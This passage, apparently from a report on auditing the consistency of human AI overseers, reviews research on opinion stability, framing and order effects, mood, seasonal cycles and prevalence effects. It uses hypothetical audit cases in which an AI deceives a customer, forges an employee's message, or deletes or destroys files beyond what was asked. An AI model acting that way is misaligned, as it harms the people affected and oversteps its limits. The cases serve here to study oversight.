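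These 153 people may have changed their minds, or they may have answered haphazardly. They spent less time on each case than the group of 55, which suggests that some were not thinking very hard. The measure of shifting weights can't show which explanation is right, because it adds up the changes between sessions and so would grow even if the answers were random. But the researchers also trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. In three of four such tests, the model's predictions for this group got worse as the number of choices since the training session increased. Random answers would make the predictions worse by the same amount at every distance from that session. So some of these people probably did change how they decided over the two weeks, although growing fatigue could also make the predictions get steadily worse.

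### The same dispute about political opinions

Political scientists have argued about these explanations since the 1960s. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the debate, which began with a survey that put the same policy questions to Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Answers two years apart correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that real changes of opinion could not explain this. National totals had barely moved, so huge numbers of people would have had to change their minds in opposite directions and cancel each other out. Answers also matched about as well four years apart as two years apart.

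Converse proposed that some people have a real opinion that never changes, while the rest have none and in effect toss a coin. A third survey can test this. Suppose 200 people out of 1,000 have real opinions and 800 guess between two sides. About 400 of the guessers will switch sides between the first two surveys, and their second and third answers should be uncorrelated. The other 600 or so, who gave the same answer twice, include the 200 with real opinions and about 400 guessers, so their second and third answers should correlate at about 0.33. Converse's model predicted the actual correlations almost perfectly for one question, about power and housing. It fitted the others less well, and Converse allowed that a few people had really changed their minds on those.

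Others blamed the questions for the inconsistency Converse found. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated that vague questions and answer options account for nearly all of it. On this view, people have stable opinions but cannot tell exactly what they are being asked or which option fits. Converse replied that the team that wrote these questions had also written questions in other areas that people answered consistently.

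Smith thinks both sides draw the line too sharply, because opinions range from firm through weak and confused to absent. He cites evidence that some people invent an answer when they have no view. In a 1978 experiment that asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know when interviewers didn't offer that answer, and 22.4% said so when they did. Some reversals in the kidney studies, where everyone had to pick a patient, may also come from people who had no view.

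Achen's explanation does not fit the kidney studies well, because they state every fact precisely, but it may fit overseers better. The question "Is this answer harmful?" is vague, so an overseer with firm values could still read "harmful" differently on two days. A developer could test this by defining the term more exactly. Reversals should become rarer if vagueness causes them, but not if they happen because overseers have no view of the case.

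Converse and these critics agreed that people had rarely changed their minds. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested this in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, with 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey which interviewed several groups of adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey compared "active updating", in which people make lasting adjustments to their last answer, with "settled dispositions", in which each answer departs temporarily from a fixed baseline.

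Suppose someone answers 2 and then 6 on a ten-point scale. Under active updating, the third answer should be about 6, because the latest answer contains everything relevant. Under settled dispositions, it should be about 4, the average of the two, because both answers are equally good evidence of the person's baseline. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight to give the second answer when predicting the third. A weight of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and a weight closer to 1 means that at least some people have updated.

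About 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating, and most of the others showed only weak signs. In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used all three answers rather than only predicting the last. They analyzed each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 sets of data. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these sets and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions showed updating in every group, and all three concern behavior rather than moral views: whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home or went to bars.

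Someone with no opinion who answers at random also fits the settled dispositions model, because their answers vary around a fixed average, so these results do not show that people answer consistently. The method separates changes of mind from noise, but it cannot distinguish error from indecision within that noise. It also cannot measure how many people changed their minds. Random error pulls the estimated weight towards 0.5, which can hide some updating, while a few people who make large, lasting changes can raise the estimate for the whole group.

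### Heise's method for three dates

An auditor who has scores from three dates can estimate how much of the inconsistency is noise. The sociologist David Heise published a method for this in 1969. As R Documentation's *heise* explains, it produces one figure for reliability and three for stability. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. Stability means the correlation between people's true positions on two dates, with the noise removed. (This differs from stability in the kidney studies, which is the share of answers that match a person's usual choice.)

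Noise weakens every correlation between two dates by the same factor, the reliability. If *r*₁₂ is the retest correlation between the first and second dates, and *s*₁₂ the stability between them, then:

- *r*₁₂ = reliability × *s*₁₂
- *r*₂₃ = reliability × *s*₂₃
- *r*₁₃ = reliability × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃

Multiplying *r*₁₂ by *r*₂₃ and dividing by *r*₁₃ cancels both stabilities and leaves:

reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

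Suppose overseers' strictness scores correlate at 0.70 between January and April, 0.72 between April and July, and 0.63 between January and July. The reliability is 0.70 × 0.72 / 0.63 = 0.80. Dividing the first two correlations by 0.80 gives stabilities of 0.875 and 0.90, and multiplying these gives a stability of 0.79 over the six months. An auditor who treated the raw correlation of 0.63 as the stability would overestimate how much the overseers had changed. If all three correlations had been 0.70, the reliability would have been 0.70 and the stability 1, so all the inconsistency would have been noise.

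The method assumes that scores are equally reliable on every date and that errors on one date are unrelated to errors on another. If overseers remember a mistaken answer and repeat it, the second assumption fails and the error looks like a real view. Answering a question can also change later answers. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found that taking part once affected later responses to at least some questions.

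The formula for *r*₁₃ also assumes that each change starts from the person's latest position, with no pull back towards an earlier one. Kiley and Vaisey object that this presupposes active updating, when the question is whether people update at all. If an influence affects two neighboring dates and then fades, the method will count some of it as real change. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, even small departures from the assumption can badly distort the result, and the estimates can be very imprecise when stability is low. With 100 overseers in the example, chance could easily lower the January–July correlation from 0.63 to 0.57, which would raise the estimated reliability from 0.80 to 0.88.

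Despite these problems, researchers have used the method widely. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied a version of it to 265 questions from the General Social Survey and found reliabilities above 0.85 for 80 of them. Factual questions tend to be the most reliable. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites averages of 0.85 for factual questions in the same survey and 0.66 to 0.68 for the others. People who answer factual questions reliably can evidently read a question and record their answer, so the lower figure for opinions probably has more to do with the opinions or the wording than with slips.

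The questionnaire in *Moralized Rationality* can't provide the three correlations, because one group retook it after two months and a different group after four. But its retest correlations, 0.75 at two months and 0.79 at four, allow a rough version of the same reasoning. If views changed at a steady rate, the four-month correlation should equal the two-month one multiplied by the stability over two months. That stability would be 0.79/0.75 = 1.05, which is impossible because stability can't exceed 1. The best estimate is therefore that no lasting change took place, although the groups were too small to rule out some change.

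People answered the same questionnaire's nine questions consistently within a single sitting, with an internal consistency of about 0.9. If they had only misread or misjudged individual questions, their total scores in two sittings should also have correlated at about 0.9. The actual correlation was 0.77, which suggests that something shifted a person's answers to all nine questions together, as a mood might.

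### Which explanation fits which cases

Reversals on clear cases are so rare that slips could account for nearly all of them. An auditor who finds one can ask the overseer whether they meant to change their verdict. Repeated reversals on clear cases are more worrying, even if the overseer does not settle on the opposite verdict, because wavering about something they were once certain of is itself a change. For example, an overseer might be certain in January that an AI system should not deceive a customer, but waver about it in July.

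Indecision best explains most reversals on close cases, though vague wording contributes to some. Auditors could check this by letting overseers mark a case as too close to call. If indecision is the cause, the people who reverse most often should use that option most.

Broad moral and political views mostly vary around a settled position, and lasting change over two to four years is uncommon. It does happen when circumstances change. For example, some people lastingly changed their answers to some questions about gay rights in a period when American opinion was moving quickly. Starting to work with AI systems every day is also a change of circumstances for an overseer. The low rates of lasting change in these surveys therefore indicate what to expect without such work, but they cannot show that the work has no effect.

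## How wording and order change moral judgments

People's answers also change when the wording of a case changes but the morally relevant facts stay the same (a framing effect), or when they have judged different cases beforehand (an order effect). Both effects raise an audit's noise floor because they change answers without changing values.

Unlike retest instability, wording and order effects push judgments in a particular direction. Suppose an undecided overseer approves an action half the time when the description is neutral, but 65% of the time when it mentions only the people who benefit. An auditor who uses the second description will get about 13 approvals if they ask 20 times and about 650 if they ask 1,000 times. Repetition makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 50%. Asking more overseers doesn't help either if they all read the same words. The auditor can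 discover the effect only by trying a different description.

### The disease problem

Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known example in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. Some participants read how many people each program would save, and others read how many would die.

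| Wording | Certain program | Gamble | Share choosing the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die, so both rows describe the same certain program. They also describe the same gamble, which saves 200 people on average. Yet most people chose the certain program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

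McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, examined how well this result holds for moral cases in general. They collected 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared a positive description of a moral case with an equivalent negative one. In most of these, different people read each description, and the average effect size d was 0.50. But small experiments with weak effects seemed to be missing, probably because journals prefer striking results. When the researchers added 93 hypothetical results to fill the gap, the average fell to 0.22. This correction assumes that results would scatter evenly around the average if journals published everything, so 0.22 is also an estimate.

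If 50% of people approve of an action under one description and attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 raises approval to about 59%, and an effect of 0.50 raises it to about 69%. On the same assumption, Tversky and Kahneman's original result corresponds to an effect of about 1.4, so it exaggerates how much wording usually matters. Even in experiments that used the disease problem unchanged, the average effect was 0.55 before any correction, and in experiments with other cases it was 0.46.

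The effects varied between experiments by much more than chance would explain. Before the correction, the underlying effects had a standard deviation of about 0.3 around their average of 0.5. An auditor who has reworded a case therefore can't correct for the change by subtracting a standard amount. The auditor also can't assume that only life-and-death cases are sensitive to wording, since McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between these and other cases.

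### How many people a new wording would move

In the disease problem, the two groups differed by 50 percentage points, which gives only the minimum share of people who would have chosen differently under the other wording. Suppose the same 100 people answered both versions, with no memory of their other answer, and 72 chose the certain program in one version and 22 in the other. At least 50 of them switched, but as many as 94 could have, if all 72 moved to the gamble and 22 of the remaining 28 moved the other way.

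The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, so nobody is justified in holding one without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that this follows only if framing is likely to determine what a person believes, and that Sinnott-Armstrong had not estimated how likely that is.

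Demaree-Cotton estimated the share of people whose judgment depends on the framing as the difference in responses between groups. In one experiment, a man selling a used car lies about a defect. Some participants judged the lie first with a stranger as the buyer, then an acquaintance, then a friend. Of these, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who judged the cases in the opposite order. Demaree-Cotton concludes that order determined the answer for 22% of people and that the other 78% would have given the same answer either way. Across all the significant effects in the survey, the average share who would have given the same answer was 80%. Demaree-Cotton considers that rate high enough for people to trust their intuitions provisionally, and expects everyday judgments on matters people feel strongly about to be steadier.

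McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues object that a difference between groups hides differences among individuals, and that the survey left out many published studies. The arithmetic supports their first objection. In the car example, between 22% and 46% of people could have answered differently in the other order, so between 54% and 78% would not have changed their answer. The 80% average is therefore an upper limit for those experiments, correct only if nobody moves against the general trend. However, Demaree-Cotton's average leaves out comparisons where framing made no significant difference, and including them would have raised it.

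The two sides also disagree about what to count. Demaree-Cotton excludes the disease problem because choosing a program is different from judging whether it is morally right. McDonald and colleagues include decisions about other people's lives. Overseers make this kind of decision when they approve or block an agent's next step, so McDonald and colleagues' larger collection is probably the better guide for them.

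Demaree-Cotton also points out that an average of 20% could mean either that everyone's judgment depends on the framing a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people follow the framing every time. In the second case, a few overseers in an audit would seem to have changed their values completely, and their colleagues would seem not to have changed at all. McDonald and colleagues agree that the evidence does not yet show how susceptibility to framing varies between people.

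To find out, researchers have to show both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles with experiments of this kind, with an average effect size of 0.67. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.50, because it divides the average change by the standard deviation of people's changes instead of their scores. If people's two scores correlated at 0.77, for example, a shift of 0.50 standard deviations of their scores would equal 0.74 standard deviations of their changes.

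Studies that give the same people two wordings of a case also record changes that would have happened without the new wording. On the contested kidney cases, about 19% of people's answers would differ between two occasions even with the same facts. If 35% of people reversed their verdict on such a case after a change of wording, the wording would account for only about 16 percentage points of that. To separate the two effects, researchers need a comparison group that answers the same wording twice.

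Andow (2016) argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing affects how strongly people hold their intuitions, even if the intuitions themselves are fairly stable. Auditors would see this change in ratings but not in a count of reversed verdicts.

### Whether expertise protects people

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of similar size in philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, even though moral philosophers have more practice with hypothetical cases than almost anyone. One pair of cases compared taking a life vest from a drowning person with failing to give them one. According to Demaree-Cotton's survey, 38% of philosophers rated the two as equally bad or good when they judged the taking first, and 25% when they judged the failure first. The shares were 42% and 23% for other academics, and 44% and 33% for people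 outside universities.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then ran a larger study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), to see whether reflection or more specific expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway car will kill five people unless someone acts. One version was Switch, in which the person diverts the car onto a side track, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which the person pushes a hiker into the car's path, or Drop, in which they pull a lever that drops someone into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad.

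| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People rated each case more like the one they had just judged. Ratings of Switch changed most, from slightly good to slightly bad, and order effects were no smaller among philosophers than among the other participants. Wording also strongly affected both groups. On problems like the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% did when they were described as lives saved. For the other participants, the shares were 83% and 43%.

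Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other half, but order and framing affected their judgments no less. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. These subgroups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, an auditor should not assume that wording won't affect overseers who feel sure of their views.

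Some researchers deny that such responses are mistakes. Mandel argued in 2014 that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make it sensible to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this because the wording of the first problem pulled participants' answers to the second towards those people usually give under that wording. If people were responding only to what the sentences meant, the earlier problem should have made no difference. Whether or not the responses are mistakes, an overseer who reads two descriptions differently has not changed their values, so an auditor does not need to settle the question.

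In a later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. In one, a man can divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should do it, with the result described either as "the five swimmers being saved" or as "the fisherman being killed". Across all five scenarios, framing affected both groups significantly. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but that difference could have been due to chance.

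The shark wording had a significant effect only on laypeople. Among philosophers, only the scenario based on the disease problem showed a clear effect by itself. Wiegmann acknowledged that the philosophers' advantage on the shark case would not remain significant after correcting for testing several scenarios. Horvath and Wiegmann also think that nobody could have predicted, without an experiment, where philosophers would do better. The same is probably true of overseers, so they would need to be tested on the kinds of cases they judge.

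### Cases and formats that are easy to influence

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, propose that order changes judgments only of actions that people normally consider acceptable, and only when an action they consider unacceptable comes immediately before. In their experiment, as Demaree-Cotton reports it, 32% of participants said it was wrong to divert the trolley when they judged the cases from most to least acceptable, and 68% said so in the reverse order. The share who said it was wrong to push the man hardly differed, at 76% and 80%. Only 25 people judged the cases in each order, so these percentages are rough. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger study found a small order effect for pushing the man too, which suggests that the rule usually holds but has exceptions.

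In an audit, then, the cases most open to influence are often the ones overseers would narrowly approve. For example, overseers may think a coding agent acted reasonably in deleting a few files to finish an urgent repair if they see that case by itself, but recklessly if they see it after a case in which an agent destroyed a company's records.

Showing cases together can change judgments even more than showing them in sequence. People often approve of a harm that is a side effect of saving others but reject the same harm when it is the means of saving them. Barak Corren et al. (2016) found that this distinction tended to disappear when people considered two such problems together. Some then favored acting in both, and others in neither. In *Moral preference reversals*, people who rated two cases separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly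 to save a few. The ranking reversed when people saw the two cases together.

How a question is asked matters too. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested whether people answer differently when asked if an action is "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", because such differences could make studies that use different words impossible to compare. Asking people to explain their answers may also shift them. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes research in which people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, while their sensitivity to consequences did not change. If a developer starts asking overseers for written reasons halfway through the year, they might judge rule-breaking more strictly even though their values have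 not changed.

### Letting people reconsider

People can remove some of these inconsistencies themselves. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and later rated them again. They first rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs. The second time, they rated both cases equally in 46% of these inconsistent pairs and reduced the difference in another 17%. The difference stayed the same in 30% and grew in 7%.

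The first ratings differed by only about one point per pair on average, and many of those differences could have arisen because people rate the same case differently at different times. Inconsistency later fell by an average of 23% among people who saw the cases again one at a time, 38% among those who saw each pair side by side, and 48% among those who also saw their first ratings and had to say whether these were consistent. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. Random variation can't explain these declines, because it would create about as much new inconsistency as it removed.

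An audit could use overseers' reconsidered answers, which should depend less on wording and order, but it would have to offer the same chance to reconsider on every date. If overseers could revise their answers in July but not in January, their corrections would look like changes of view. An audit that showed pairs side by side would also have to do so on every date, since this can alter the verdicts as well as make them more consistent.

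Another person may be better at finding inconsistencies in someone's moral judgments. In two experiments with representative British samples, people noticed inconsistency more often in someone else's judgments than in their own (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025, *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*). They spent more time reviewing other people's judgments, but this explained only a small part of the difference.

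### How a reordered audit can look like drift

Suppose 100 overseers rate two cases in January on the seven-point scale from the trolley study. In the first, an AI agent forges a message from an employee to stop a fault that would wipe five colleagues' files. In the second, the agent stops the same fault by deleting one employee's files. When the overseers rate the cases again in July, the audit software happens to show the deletion case first.

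If order matters as much here as it did for Switch, the average rating of the deletion case will fall from 4.2 to 3.2. The overseers will seem to have moved from slight disapproval to slight approval after six months of working with AI, although nobody's values have changed. Chance alone would rarely move the average of 100 overseers by even half a point, so the auditor would have good reason to rule out chance and could easily conclude that their values had drifted. With 1,000 overseers, this mistaken conclusion would look even more certain.

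A third test in October might not expose the mistake. If the auditor repeated July's order, the new ratings would persist, as they would after a real change of mind. Most of the change should disappear if the auditor went back to January's order.

The simplest protection is to keep the wording, order and instructions the same on every date. Any bias they introduce then affects both sets of answers and largely cancels out when the auditor compares them. But a fixed order makes the cases easier to remember. The auditor can instead shuffle the cases separately for each overseer on each date, much as the kidney researchers shuffled patient descriptions. This turns a bias that all overseers share into random variation, which averages out across many overseers but makes each person's results noisier.

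If the auditor has to use two versions, half of the overseers can start with each and then swap. Suppose the average rating falls by 1.3 points among those who switch from January's order to July's, and rises by 0.7 among those who switch the other way. The order effect pushes the two groups in opposite directions, so it cancels in the average of the two changes:

change unrelated to order = (−1.3 + 0.7) / 2 = −0.3

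If order affects both groups equally, the order effect is half the difference between them, or (−1.3 − 0.7) / 2 = −1.0. The remaining fall of 0.3 points could be drift, reasoned revision or something that affected everyone, such as mood or season.

The work overseers do just before an audit may also affect their judgments. Someone who has spent the morning blocking dangerous requests may rate the first audit case differently from someone who has spent it correcting grammar. Nobody seems to have measured this in overseers, but an auditor can easily reduce the risk by starting everyone with the same few practice cases and leaving those out of the results.

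## Mood, season and other influences that move many people at once

A shared shift is a temporary change that moves many people's judgments in the same direction at once, such as a week of stricter judgments after a scandal in the news. An auditor can keep the wording and order of the questions constant but not the news or the weather, so answers to the same questions may still show a shared shift between January and July.

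Like the effects of wording, a shared shift does not average out when an auditor tests more overseers. Suppose individual changes between two dates have a standard deviation of *i*, and shared shifts have a typical size of *s*. The average change among *n* overseers will typically miss the true change by:

error = √(*s*² + *i*² / *n*)

A larger group reduces only the second term. In the table below, the unit is the standard deviation of people's scores, *i* is 0.68 (the value for a retest correlation of 0.77) and *s* is 0.1.

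| Overseers tested | Error from individual variation alone | Error with shared shifts included |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

An auditor who tested 1,000 overseers and ignored shared shifts would think the average was about five times as accurate as it is. Spreading each round of tests over several weeks reduces the effect of influences that last a day or two, because different overseers then answer under different conditions. It does little about influences that last for months, so the auditor also needs a comparison group that feels the same influences but does not work with AI.

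### Disgust and other passing moods

Psychologists who study how mood affects moral judgment have studied disgust in particular, because people can feel it when nobody has done anything wrong. Anger usually involves believing that somebody has behaved badly, so an experimenter who makes people angry may also be giving them a moral opinion.

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes the early experiments. In 2005, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". They then judged the behavior in a story more harshly if the story contained their word. In 2008, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues exposed people to a foul-smelling spray, sat them at a filthy desk, asked them to write about a disgusting experience or showed them a revolting toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*.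 The smell made people's moral judgments harsher in general, but the other three methods did so only for people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

Such results supported the popular claim that gut feelings drive moral judgment and even an irrelevant smell can make people condemn each other. Landy and Goodwin tested this by combining 50 published and unpublished experiments. On average, disgust made judgments slightly harsher (d = 0.11). If half of a group would normally approve of an action, an effect of that size would lower approval to about 46%.

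Even this small effect may not be real. The average was 0.17 in published experiments and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. As in the research on framing, small experiments with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published research. When Landy and Goodwin added ten hypothetical results to fill the gap, the published average fell to −0.01. They also consider 0.11 an upper limit because many experiments had other flaws that could have inflated it.

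Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz found one of the largest effects in an experiment published in 2011. They gave each of 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and asked how wrong six actions were, including shoplifting and eating one's own dead dog. Those who had the bitter drink judged the actions 1.09 standard deviations more harshly than those who had water.

Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated this experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, 2020). The bitter drink did disgust participants, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgust on average, compared with 1.4 for water. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. Individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 14 points, so ratings after the bitter drink and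 after water differed by only about 0.12 standard deviations. Disgust probably doesn't explain even this difference, since ratings were slightly higher after fruit punch than after the bitter drink.

Passing disgust may make moral judgments slightly harsher, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, or it may have no effect. It does not seem to make people behave less ethically. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) repeated three earlier experiments with 1,239 people and found no effect.

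People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between the two tendencies. But this correlation describes how people differ from each other rather than how one person changes. An overseer who is easily disgusted in January will probably still be easily disgusted in July, so the trait affects both sets of answers.

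Anger might affect overseers' judgments more than disgust does, because AI misconduct usually involves harm or unfairness. In one experiment that Landy and Goodwin describe, an irritating noise made people judge harm and unfairness more harshly, while the sound of someone vomiting affected only judgments of "purity" violations, such as taboo sexual or eating practices. However, the disgust experiments also looked convincing before anyone repeated them with large samples. Even if anger has a real effect, it would change overseers' average judgment much only if many of them were angry at the same time.

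### A seasonal cycle in some moral values

Season affects everyone in a region at once, and it may change which moral values people emphasize. *Do moral values change with the seasons?* (Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller, 2024) analyzed how 232,975 Americans answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on a public website between 2011 and 2020. Support for loyalty, authority and purity was highest in March and September and lowest in June and December. Support for care and fairness had no consistent seasonal pattern.

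The researchers first found the cycle in the answers from 2017 and 2018. They then registered a plan to look for it in the other eight years, and found it in all of them except 2019.

The cycle accounted for about 14% of the weekly variation in average support for these three values. For individuals the effect was much smaller, with a standardized coefficient of 0.08. Hohm and colleagues modeled the cycle as a sine wave, which has a standard deviation of about 0.71 when it runs between −1 and 1. If people's answers were spread evenly over the year, support rose and fell by 0.08 / 0.71 = 0.11 standard deviations around its midpoint. The gap between a peak and a low was therefore about 0.23 standard deviations, twice the uncorrected effect of disgust.

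A gap of this size could mislead an auditor. In a group of 100 overseers with a retest correlation of 0.77, individual variation alone would rarely move the average by more than 0.13 standard deviations. Whether the season shows up depends on the dates of the audit:

| First audit | Second audit | Expected seasonal change in loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Late June | −0.23 |
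| Mid-January | Mid-April | +0.15 |
| Mid-January | Mid-July | 0 |

The last row is zero because the American cycle repeats every six months. Vartanova and colleagues could easily have missed this cycle in their pandemic study, because the people who took the full questionnaire twice did so about six months apart.

Different people answered the questionnaire each week, so the seasonal cycle might have come from changes in who visited the website rather than changes in anyone's values. Hohm and colleagues checked this with another 24,199 Americans, who had also reported their politics, gender, age, income and religiosity. Women were overrepresented in spring, and older and wealthier people in summer and winter. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the cycle became stronger and statistically significant, which it had not been before. That makes a changing mix of visitors a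 less likely explanation, but visitors may also have differed in unrecorded ways. Testing the same people in different seasons would give better evidence.

The researchers found similar cycles in Canada and Australia, although the Australian one was weaker. In the United Kingdom, support for loyalty, authority and purity dipped in summer but not in winter. British overseers tested in January and again in July could therefore seem to care less about these values in July, while American overseers tested on the same dates would not. The safest choice is to repeat an audit in the same month of the year.

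Anxiety may explain part of the cycle. Americans reported more anxiety in spring and autumn, and searched Google more often for "anxiety" and "anxious". Earlier research had linked a sense of threat to stronger support for loyalty, authority and purity. But anxiety accounted for only about a tenth of the cycle when the researchers measured it by people's own reports, and about a fifth when they measured it by searches. Self-reported stress and depression didn't help explain the cycle.

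The season may not matter much for many overseers. Whether a chatbot deceived a customer or harmed a user is mainly a question of fairness and care, and those values showed no reliable seasonal cycle. Season is more likely to affect judgments about authority and loyalty, such as whether an agent should obey a questionable instruction from its employer or report it to someone outside the company.

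### Parole rulings before and after a break

Judgments might also shift over the course of a day, which would matter if overseers took one audit in the morning and the next just before lunch. The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which studied how experienced judges' rulings in Israeli parole hearings changed between food breaks. The data covered eight judges on 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011).

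A morning snack and a lunch break divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers cautiously suggested that making many decisions in a row tires judges, who then fall back on the easier choice of refusing the request.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculates that this drop corresponds to an effect size of 1.96, which is far larger than mental fatigue would probably cause. When 23 laboratories tested mental fatigue in a total of 2,142 people, the average effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

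The order of the cases could explain some of the drop. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. These prisoners were also less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the rate still fell after they accounted for legal representation, but they did not report whether it fell by as much.

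Glöckner suggests another explanation, which does not require judges to become any stricter. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2. A judge who wants to finish before lunch may avoid starting a case that looks long. In Glöckner's simulation, only 12% of favorable cases would fit into the last five minutes of a session, compared with 46% of unfavorable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favorable, the share among those that fit would be:

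(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%

The postponed cases would then come first after the break and would raise the rate of favorable rulings at the start of the next session. A simulation of a judge who decided every case without error or bias produced a drop about as large as the real one.

This explanation assumes that judges could roughly guess how long the next case would take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges did not know the details in advance, but the thickness of a file or the presence of a lawyer might have been enough for a guess. When Glöckner removed this foresight from his simulation, the drop disappeared. A smaller drop returned when he excluded the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done, and made each ruling slightly more likely to match the one before. Judges may still become stricter as they tire, but the parole rulings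 do not show by how much.

An auditor who relies on records of everyday approvals could make a similar mistake. Suppose overseers leave complicated requests from AI agents until after lunch, and complicated requests more often deserve a refusal. Refusals will then be more common in the afternoon even if nobody's standards change. Auditors can avoid this problem by repeating the same cases in a random order. They can also limit any real effect of tiredness on the results by always testing each overseer at the same time of day.

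### When bad cases become rare

Overseers of the same AI system also share a changing mix of cases. As developers improve the system, clearly bad actions become rarer, which can change how overseers judge the remaining actions.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 Harvard students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead.

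For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the share stayed at a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4%. By the end, the second group rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, although nobody had given them a reason to become stricter. The first group's standards stayed the same.

The same thing happened with colors. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue, even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or offered them money to stay consistent. The researchers tested the warnings and payments only with dots, so either might work better on moral judgments.

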